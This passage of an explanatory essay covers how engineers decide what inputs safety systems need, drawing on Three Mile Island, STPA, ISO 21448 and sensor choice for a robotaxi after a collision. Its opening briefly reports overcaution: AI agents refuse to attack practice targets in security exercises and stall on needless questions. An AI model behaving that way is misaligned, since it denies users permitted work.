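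Such caution makes agents less useful in environments meant for experiments. In a security exercise, the agent would refuse to attack even the practice target unless the instructions named it. In staging, it would keep stopping to ask about test data that nobody needs. Anthropic faced a similar trade-off when it trained Mythos 5. It chose a version trained with a penalty for unnecessary questions and without some exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish a task. Staff found this version much more usable, but Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave out those exercises.

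There would be far fewer interruptions if the caution applied only to actions that nobody can undo. Agents may be poor at identifying those actions, since the ones Ji and colleagues tested acted almost as readily when the possible damage was large as when it was small. The harness or the hosting service can identify them instead, allowing edits to a test file but holding any request to delete a storage volume.

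## How designers work out which inputs a system needs

A hosting service can hold back a request to delete live data only if somebody has worked out beforehand that it should check for live data. The US nuclear industry began to work out what information its operators needed more systematically after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The operators there had many instruments, but none directly showed the two facts they most needed, which were whether a relief valve had closed and how much water covered the reactor core.

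### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m., the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to let out steam. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the electric power holding the valve open was off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. The light showed only the command sent to the valve, so it looked the same whether the valve had closed or stuck open.

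The operators also needed to know whether water covered the reactor core. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the vessel around the core had no water-level instrument because it was always full in normal operation. The operators relied on the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that controls the system's pressure. That level is a reliable guide only while the rest of the system is full of water. During the accident, steam formed in the reactor and pushed water into the pressurizer, so the level there rose while the reactor was losing water.

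The operators had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they cut the flow of emergency cooling water from about 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. In the first 100 minutes, the system lost about 32,000 gallons of coolant, more than a third of its supply. The core partially melted, although the NRC reports no detectable effects on anyone's health.

Other instruments showed signs of the leak. The drain pipe below the valve reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure gave 200°F as a sign of an open valve. But a slight leak had kept the pipe near 200°F for some time before the accident, so the operators discounted the reading. They also had to deal with about 100 alarms within minutes. Someone with more time could have worked out what was happening, and the operators did close a backup valve after 2 hours and 22 minutes. A light connected to the valve itself would have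 been much easier to interpret.

### Starting from the decision

NRC revised its Regulatory Guide 1.97, on instruments for use during accidents, because of lessons from Three Mile Island. The new version, *Instrumentation for Light-Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants to Assess Plant and Environs Conditions* (1980), groups the variables a plant should measure by what people need them for.

| Type | What the operators need to know | Example |
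|---|---|---|
| A | When to take a planned action that no automatic system takes | Depends on the plant |
| B | Whether the plant is achieving a safety function, such as cooling the core | Water level in the reactor vessel |
| C | Whether a barrier that holds in radioactive material has failed or may fail | Coolant temperature at the core exit |
| D | Whether a particular safety system is working | Position of the relief valve |
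| E | How much radioactive material is escaping | Radiation inside the containment building |

For each safety function, the designer looks for the "key variable", the one that most directly shows whether the plant is achieving that function. Sometimes it takes several variables to show this. The designer then works out the range, accuracy and speed of the measurement, how long the operators will need it, where the sensors should be, and what heat or radiation they must withstand.

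The guide recommends sensors that measure the variable directly and allows an indirect measurement only if the designer has shown by analysis that it is unambiguous. Pressurizer level would not qualify as a measure of water in the reactor, because steam can push it up. If two displays of the same variable could disagree and mislead the operators, the designer should add another channel that measures either the same variable or a different one with a known relationship to it. Similarly, an aircraft's speed and climb can reveal a faulty angle-of-attack vane.

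An instrument's range also has to cover accidents worse than the designers planned for. For example, the pressure gauge in a concrete containment building should read up to three times the pressure the building was designed to withstand.

The 1980 guide set a minimum list of variables for every plant. IEEE (2002), the engineering standards body, replaced the fixed list with criteria for choosing variables. The NRC endorsed a later version of that standard in *Criteria for Accident Monitoring Instrumentation for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019). Inspectors can check a list more easily, but criteria also work for a reactor that the people who wrote the list had never seen.

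### A robotaxi that has just hit something

The same reasoning applies to a robotaxi that has stopped after a collision and must decide whether to move. In 2023, a Cruise car in this situation wrongly decided to move and dragged a pedestrian.

The designer begins with situations that call for opposite actions. The car should stay where it is if a person is underneath it, caught against the bodywork or lying in front of a wheel, or if a bystander is kneeling beside it to help. But it should move if it has hit only a traffic cone and is blocking an ambulance, or if it has stopped on a railway crossing with a train approaching and nobody is near the wheels.

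Some of these situations can produce very similar sensor readings. A cone under the bumper might cause the same jolt and the same gap in the lidar picture as a leg. The designer needs at least one input that differs between the two situations, or a single action that is acceptable in both. Three methods help designers find such pairs, and each tends to reveal some that the others miss.

### Tracing an unsafe action back to its inputs

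System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) works backwards from an unsafe action to the information that action was based on. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps.

The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as an injury, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system, such as "the car moves while a person is under it or against it". A camera failure is one possible cause of this hazard, not a hazard itself, and an analyst who starts from causes can easily overlook others. The analyst then restates the hazard as a safety constraint, that the car must not move while a person is under it or against it. A second constraint covers violations of the first, requiring the car to detect the person and stop.

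Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. The car's software commands the motors and brakes and receives sensor readings. A remote operator can tell the car to hold still and receives its video. A bystander at the kerb may have information that neither the software nor the operator has, but the diagram may show no line from the bystander to the car.

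The analyst then considers how each command could be unsafe. Harm could come from giving the command, failing to give it, giving it at the wrong moment, or continuing it for too long or too short a time. For example, "pull over" is unsafe if a person is under the car, if the car gives the command before checking, or if it continues after the wheels meet resistance.

In the last step, the analyst looks for reasons why the unsafe command might occur. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, describes these as a chain in which the controller gives the command because of a false belief, the belief comes from wrong or missing feedback, and the feedback problem has its own cause, such as a failed sensor.

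A computer can act on a false signal even when no part has broken. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose computer turns off the landing thrusters in mid-air because the legs vibrate as they unfold and set off the touchdown signal. NASA considers this the most likely reason it lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999.

In the robotaxi example, the software operates as if nobody is under the car when someone is. There may be no sensor covering that space, or a camera may show the person's legs while the software passes on only objects it can classify. The software may also have placed the impact on the wrong side of the car, or deleted its record of a pedestrian when it lost track of her. Each cause leads to a different design requirement, and only a missing sensor requires new hardware.

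The last step also covers safe commands that have no effect. If the crash has damaged the brakes and the car is on a hill, it may roll after the software has commanded it to hold. The software therefore needs to detect whether the car is moving, because a record of the brake command, like the light at Three Mile Island, shows only what was commanded.

STPA treats people as controllers too. *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2020) analyses a plane crash in which the pilot raised the nose at low speed, believing that the automatic throttle would add power. The pilot had too little feedback to tell whether it would. The analysis identifies an input that the cockpit could provide, although an investigator could also record the crash as pilot error.

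The result depends a good deal on the analyst, especially in the last step. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal structure for that step, partly to help newcomers who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

### Hazards without a fault

Traditional car safety engineering focuses on faults, such as a broken wire or a software crash. ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the sensors or algorithms are not good enough.

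The standard distinguishes a weakness in the system, called a "functional insufficiency", from a "triggering condition", which is something in the situation that turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour. For example, a lidar that cannot detect objects within half a metre of the car has a functional insufficiency, but it may operate for years without harming anyone. A person falling against the bumper would be a triggering condition.

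A designer following the standard describes what the system should do and where it will operate, identifies the hazards, and then looks for insufficiencies and triggering conditions. For the robotaxi, these might include a dark coat at night, slush on a camera, a wheel raised on a kerb, or a person lying where the bodywork blocks the view. The designer can then add a sensor, improve the software, restrict the operating domain or change the fallback, and test whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

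The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the designers know about them. Engineers can test the known hazardous situations directly. They try to find the unknown ones before customers do, using varied simulations, long test drives and random combinations of conditions.

Testing can take a long time even when the hazard is known. To show with 95% confidence that the car misses fewer than one in 1,000 people underneath it, engineers need about 3,000 independent trials without a miss. They can stage the trials with dummies, but the result applies only to the positions, clothing and weather tested.

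### Guidewords for what a car perceives

Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, doubt that the emerging SOTIF methods are rich enough for complex autonomous systems. They adapted a method in which chemical engineers combine a quantity, such as the flow through a pipe, with prompts such as "more", "less" or "reverse". Their version applies similar prompts to what a car perceives.

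Molloy and McDermid look for cases where the car's model of its surroundings, or of itself, differs significantly from reality. The decision-making software has to rely on this model, so it can choose a dangerous action even if its logic is correct.

The analyst starts with hazards already identified for the whole car and describes a specific scenario, including the type of road, the weather, what triggers the action and what success and failure would look like. The analyst then applies each guideword to one piece of information the car needs and records each deviation in a table, along with its possible consequences, its causes and any new safety requirement. The table below applies six of the ten guidewords to information about people under or against the robotaxi.

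| Guideword | What the car perceives | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| No | Nobody, although a person is underneath | Drive off |
| Part of | A leg beside the car, but not the rest of the person | Steer away from the leg and drag the person |
| As well as | A person who is not there, perhaps because of a plastic bag | Block the road |
| Other than | Debris in place of a person | Drive over the person |
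| Late | The person, but only after the car has started to move | Drag the person before stopping |
| Intermittent | The person in some images but not others | Move off when the detection lapses |

Molloy and McDermid added the guideword "intermittent" because of real failures. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The software kept reclassifying her and discarded the record of her movement each time. At one point it predicted that she would travel along the left-turn lanes when she was crossing the road. For the robotaxi, this guideword is another reason to keep a record of anyone who disappears close to the car.

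Molloy and McDermid's main example, a lane-keeping system, also covers physically impossible readings, such as a negative distance to the car ahead. The software can catch these with a simple check. Conflicts between sensors, or between a sensor and a stored map, are harder to resolve because either source could be right.

The tables can become very large. Six pieces of information, ten guidewords and three types of road give 180 combinations for a single function. Analysts can skip combinations that repeat earlier results, but they may then also skip one that only looks like a repeat. Many deviations are also harmless. A car that briefly mistakes a cloud for a distant lorry will probably correct itself as it drives on.

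### The requirements for moving off

Together, these methods identify what the robotaxi must establish before it moves after a collision. The table lists these requirements.

| Fact to establish | Inputs | When they fail | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is under the car | Underbody sensor; record of anyone who disappeared close to the car | Dirt; a person the car never detected | Stay, and ask for someone to look underneath |
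| Nobody is against the car or in front of a wheel | Short-range sensors on all sides | Crash damage; mud; darkness, for cameras | Stay, and request a remote check |
| The object it hit was not a person | Impact sensors; recorded video | A soft or low impact; inputs that disagree | Treat the object as a person |
| The car is stationary | Wheel-speed and motion sensors | Wheels locked while the car slides | Apply every available brake |
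| Staying is more dangerous than moving | Cameras; map; fire sensors; remote operator | Wrong map position; lost connection | Stay, switch on the hazard lights and call for help |

The first two inputs have to work after a crash, when they are most likely to be damaged, and they have to report before the brakes release. If they report half a second later, the car will already be dragging the person. The designer should also specify how small an object the underbody sensor must detect and whether it must cover the area behind each wheel, because a requirement such as "senses the space under the car" is too vague to test.

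Staying still is not always a safe fallback for an automated car. If a person is under the car on a railway crossing and a train is coming, both staying and moving could kill someone, and better sensors cannot change that. The designer has to prevent the situation, for instance by keeping the car off a crossing until there is room for it on the far side.

### Choosing sensors within a budget

Several combinations of sensors may meet the same requirements. *CODEI* (Milojevic, Zardini and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing among them by price, weight, power and computing needs. The method is designed for mobile robots, and the paper applies it to the design of a driverless car for city streets.

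The first step is to work out what the car has to perceive. The planning software proposes many possible paths and checks whether anything would occupy the space along each one. Milojevic and colleagues collect these checks in simulation to find out, for example, whether a car limited to 30 km/h ever needs to detect a pedestrian 50 metres away or only 10.

Designers next measure how well each sensor works with a particular detection algorithm. Milojevic and colleagues use real sensor data to estimate how often each combination of sensor and algorithm misses an object or reports one that is not there, at different distances and in different conditions. A combination covers a requirement if both error rates are below a set limit. A three-dimensional simulation also shows what the car's body hides from each mounting position.

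A computer then picks the cheapest set that covers everything. In simplified form, it solves

minimise Σ cⱼxⱼ, subject to Σ aᵢⱼxⱼ ≥ 1 for every requirement i

Here xⱼ is 1 if the design includes sensor j and 0 otherwise, cⱼ is the sensor's cost, weight or power use, and aᵢⱼ is 1 if sensor j covers requirement i. Designers can widen the search by repeating this for different vehicle bodies, planning software and computers.

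The robotaxi needs to sense the ground around and beneath it, day and night. Given the invented prices and power figures below, two designs are reasonable.

| Equipment | What it covers | Price | Power, with computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Around the car by day | $200 | 40 W |
| Cameras with infrared lamps | Around the car, day and night | $300 | 60 W |
| Short-range lidars | Around the car, day and night | $1,600 | 25 W |
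| Ultrasonic sensors | Under the car, day and night | $100 | 5 W |

The cheapest complete design uses cameras, lamps and ultrasonic sensors. It costs $400 and draws 65 watts. Replacing the cameras and lamps with lidars raises the price to $1,700 but cuts the power to 30 watts. A designer with a 50-watt limit would have to buy the lidars.

Milojevic and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their case study. Cameras were better for a cheap, light car, while lidar was better for saving energy and computing, probably because estimating distance from camera images takes more computing. More complex driving tasks needed more resources. The method also produces a more expensive design if the designer knows little about how other objects move, because the car then has to allow for movement in any direction at any speed.

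The best choice of sensors depends on the catalogue of parts, the error limits and the task, and a change in lidar prices could reverse it. These results therefore do not settle whether Tesla or Waymo has chosen correctly. The simplified formula needs only one sensor to meet each requirement, which gives no protection if that sensor breaks. A designer who wants redundancy can change the 1 to a 2, and should also require two different kinds of sensor. *CODEI* also represents positions on a flat plan of the ground, so the space under a car would probably need a separate requirement.

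### What an extra input is worth

Decision theorists measure the value of an input by how much it lowers the expected cost of the decision:

value = min over actions of E[cost] − E over readings of ( min over actions of E[cost given the reading] )

E is the probability-weighted average. The first term is the cost of the best action without the input. The second is the average cost when the system chooses the best action for each reading. If every reading leads to the same action, the two terms are equal and the input has no value for that decision.

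To apply this to the robotaxi, assume that one collision in 100 leaves a person under the car. Dragging the person counts as a loss of 1,000 units, waiting needlessly as a loss of 1, and the right choice as 0. Without a sensor, the average loss is 10 for moving and 0.99 for staying, so the car should always stay.

A sensor for the car might miss 5% of people and wrongly report a person in 10% of clear spaces. If the car moves whenever the sensor reports that the space is clear, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 0.5 from missed people and 0.99 × 0.10 × 1 = 0.099 from needless waits. The total is about 0.6, so the sensor reduces the expected loss by about 0.39 units per decision. If a needless wait counted as a loss of 5 units, as it might on a fast road, the reduction would be about ten times as large.

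In the original example, a sensor that missed 10% of people would not help, because relying on it would give an expected loss of 1.1, compared with 0.99 for always staying. The sensor helps only if it misses fewer than 8.9% of people. If dragging someone is 100,000 times as bad as a needless wait, which seems closer to most people's view, it has to miss fewer than about one person in 1,100. When the fallback does little harm and the possible harm from acting is severe, an input has to be very reliable to justify taking the risk.

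To decide whether to buy the sensor, the designer multiplies its value by the expected number of collisions and subtracts the cost of buying and maintaining it. This calculation can mislead if the initial probability is wrong. A designer who was certain that the reactor vessel at Three Mile Island would always be full would have calculated that a water-level gauge had no value. The planning tests by Tang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing worst cases, but an analyst still has to think of the missing fact before putting a value on it.

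### The costs of adding inputs

Each new alarm leaves operators less attention for the others. An operator at Three Mile Island later said he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because it gave no useful information. An automated system can process more signals than a person, but it still has to handle the false ones. A robotaxi that stops whenever any of 20 sensors reports a person will stop needlessly far more often than one with two sensors of the same quality.

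Sensors can also contradict each other. If the underbody sensor reports an object and the cameras show nothing, the car should stay still, because the cameras cannot see that space. A majority vote would give the wrong answer if three cameras outvoted the only sensor that could detect a person under the car. Designers therefore need to decide in advance which input to rely on most for each fact.

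Upkeep is easy to underestimate. If each car has four underbody sensors and each sensor fails once in ten years on average, a fleet of 1,000 cars will have about 400 failures a year. The operator needs a way to detect them, since a sensor covered in mud may report an empty space. The car can test each sensor by checking for the normal echo from the road, and should treat the sensor as unavailable if the echo is missing.

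Cameras around a car also record passers-by who have not agreed to it. As with cameras in a cockpit, designers can reduce the intrusion by keeping only the information the decision needs. An ultrasonic sensor that measures the distance to the road raises much less privacy concern than a camera that recognises faces.

An attacker can also use an input to influence the system. Satellite navigation signals, for example, are very weak when they reach an aircraft, so an attacker can jam them with noise or "spoof" them by transmitting stronger imitations that make the receiver calculate a false position. Jamming is usually easier to handle because the receiver loses its position and the crew can switch to another source, whereas a well-made false signal can look like a real one received at a different location.

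Since September 2023, many airline crews have encountered spoofing, at first mainly around Iraq and later near other conflicts. It has shifted aircraft clocks, moved the displayed position by many miles and set off terrain warnings at cruising altitude. On some aircraft, it also corrupted the inertial navigation system, which tracks movement with gyroscopes and accelerometers. That system should be an independent check on satellite positions, but its software was using them to correct its own position.

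Aircraft can check their satellite position against ground radio beacons, or against inertial equipment that does not accept satellite corrections. Some newer satellite signals carry a digital signature that helps a receiver reject imitations. But each defence adds equipment or delay, and an attacker who records and rebroadcasts a real signal can still mislead a receiver.

The robotaxi has a similar weakness if it uses its map position to decide that staying is dangerous. A false signal could wrongly show the car on a railway crossing and make it drive off with a person underneath. The car should confirm the crossing with its cameras, and a map position alone should never override evidence that a person is under the car.

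### Hazards that nobody has listed

None of these methods can guarantee that the list of hazards is complete. An STPA analyst has to name a hazard before tracing its causes, and analysts can apply the York guidewords only to information that somebody has already chosen. *CODEI* can find the cheapest design that meets all the listed requirements, but the list may omit the most important one.

The designers at Three Mile Island knew that a reactor core needs water, but they left out the level gauge because they expected the vessel to stay full. Assumptions like this are hard to find because people rarely write them down. Designers may find them by consulting operators, mechanics and people from other industries, and by checking whether past accidents could happen in the new system.

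Regulatory Guide 1.97 offers some protection against surprises by having plants monitor the safety functions themselves. An operator who can see that the water level is falling can add water without knowing which valve has failed. The NRC's *Item 34 Instruments Monitoring Radiation and Process Variables During Accidents* explains that the agency chose the variables and ranges to cover accidents beyond those the plants were designed for. A robotaxi can have a similar general check, such as stopping whenever its wheels meet unexplained resistance. A check for mechanical faults stopped the Cruise car in this way, but too late to prevent the injuries.

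Monitoring cars in service can reveal hazards that the designers missed. If an unlisted hazard occurs once in 10 million miles on average, a test programme of 1 million miles has about a 90% chance of missing it. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week will encounter it about every five weeks. ISO 21448 therefore also covers the period after a car goes on sale, when manufacturers collect reports, look for new triggering conditions and change the system if the risk is too high.

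Designers may not discover that a car lacks an input it needs until this causes an injury, and the car's own records may not show what happened. For example, a car with no sensor underneath can run over a cat and record an ordinary departure. Manufacturers also need reports from passengers, bystanders, police and repair shops, and a way to match them to the car's data. They can also learn from near misses, such as when a remote operator tells a car to wait and then finds a child beside the wheel.

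These reports have to reach someone who can act on them. In September 1977, 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The two plants' reactors came from the same manufacturer, and the Davis-Besse operators also cut back the emergency water because the pressurizer level was rising. They recognised the problem after about 20 minutes and closed a backup valve. The reactor, which had been running at low power, suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake could uncover a core at another plant, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.
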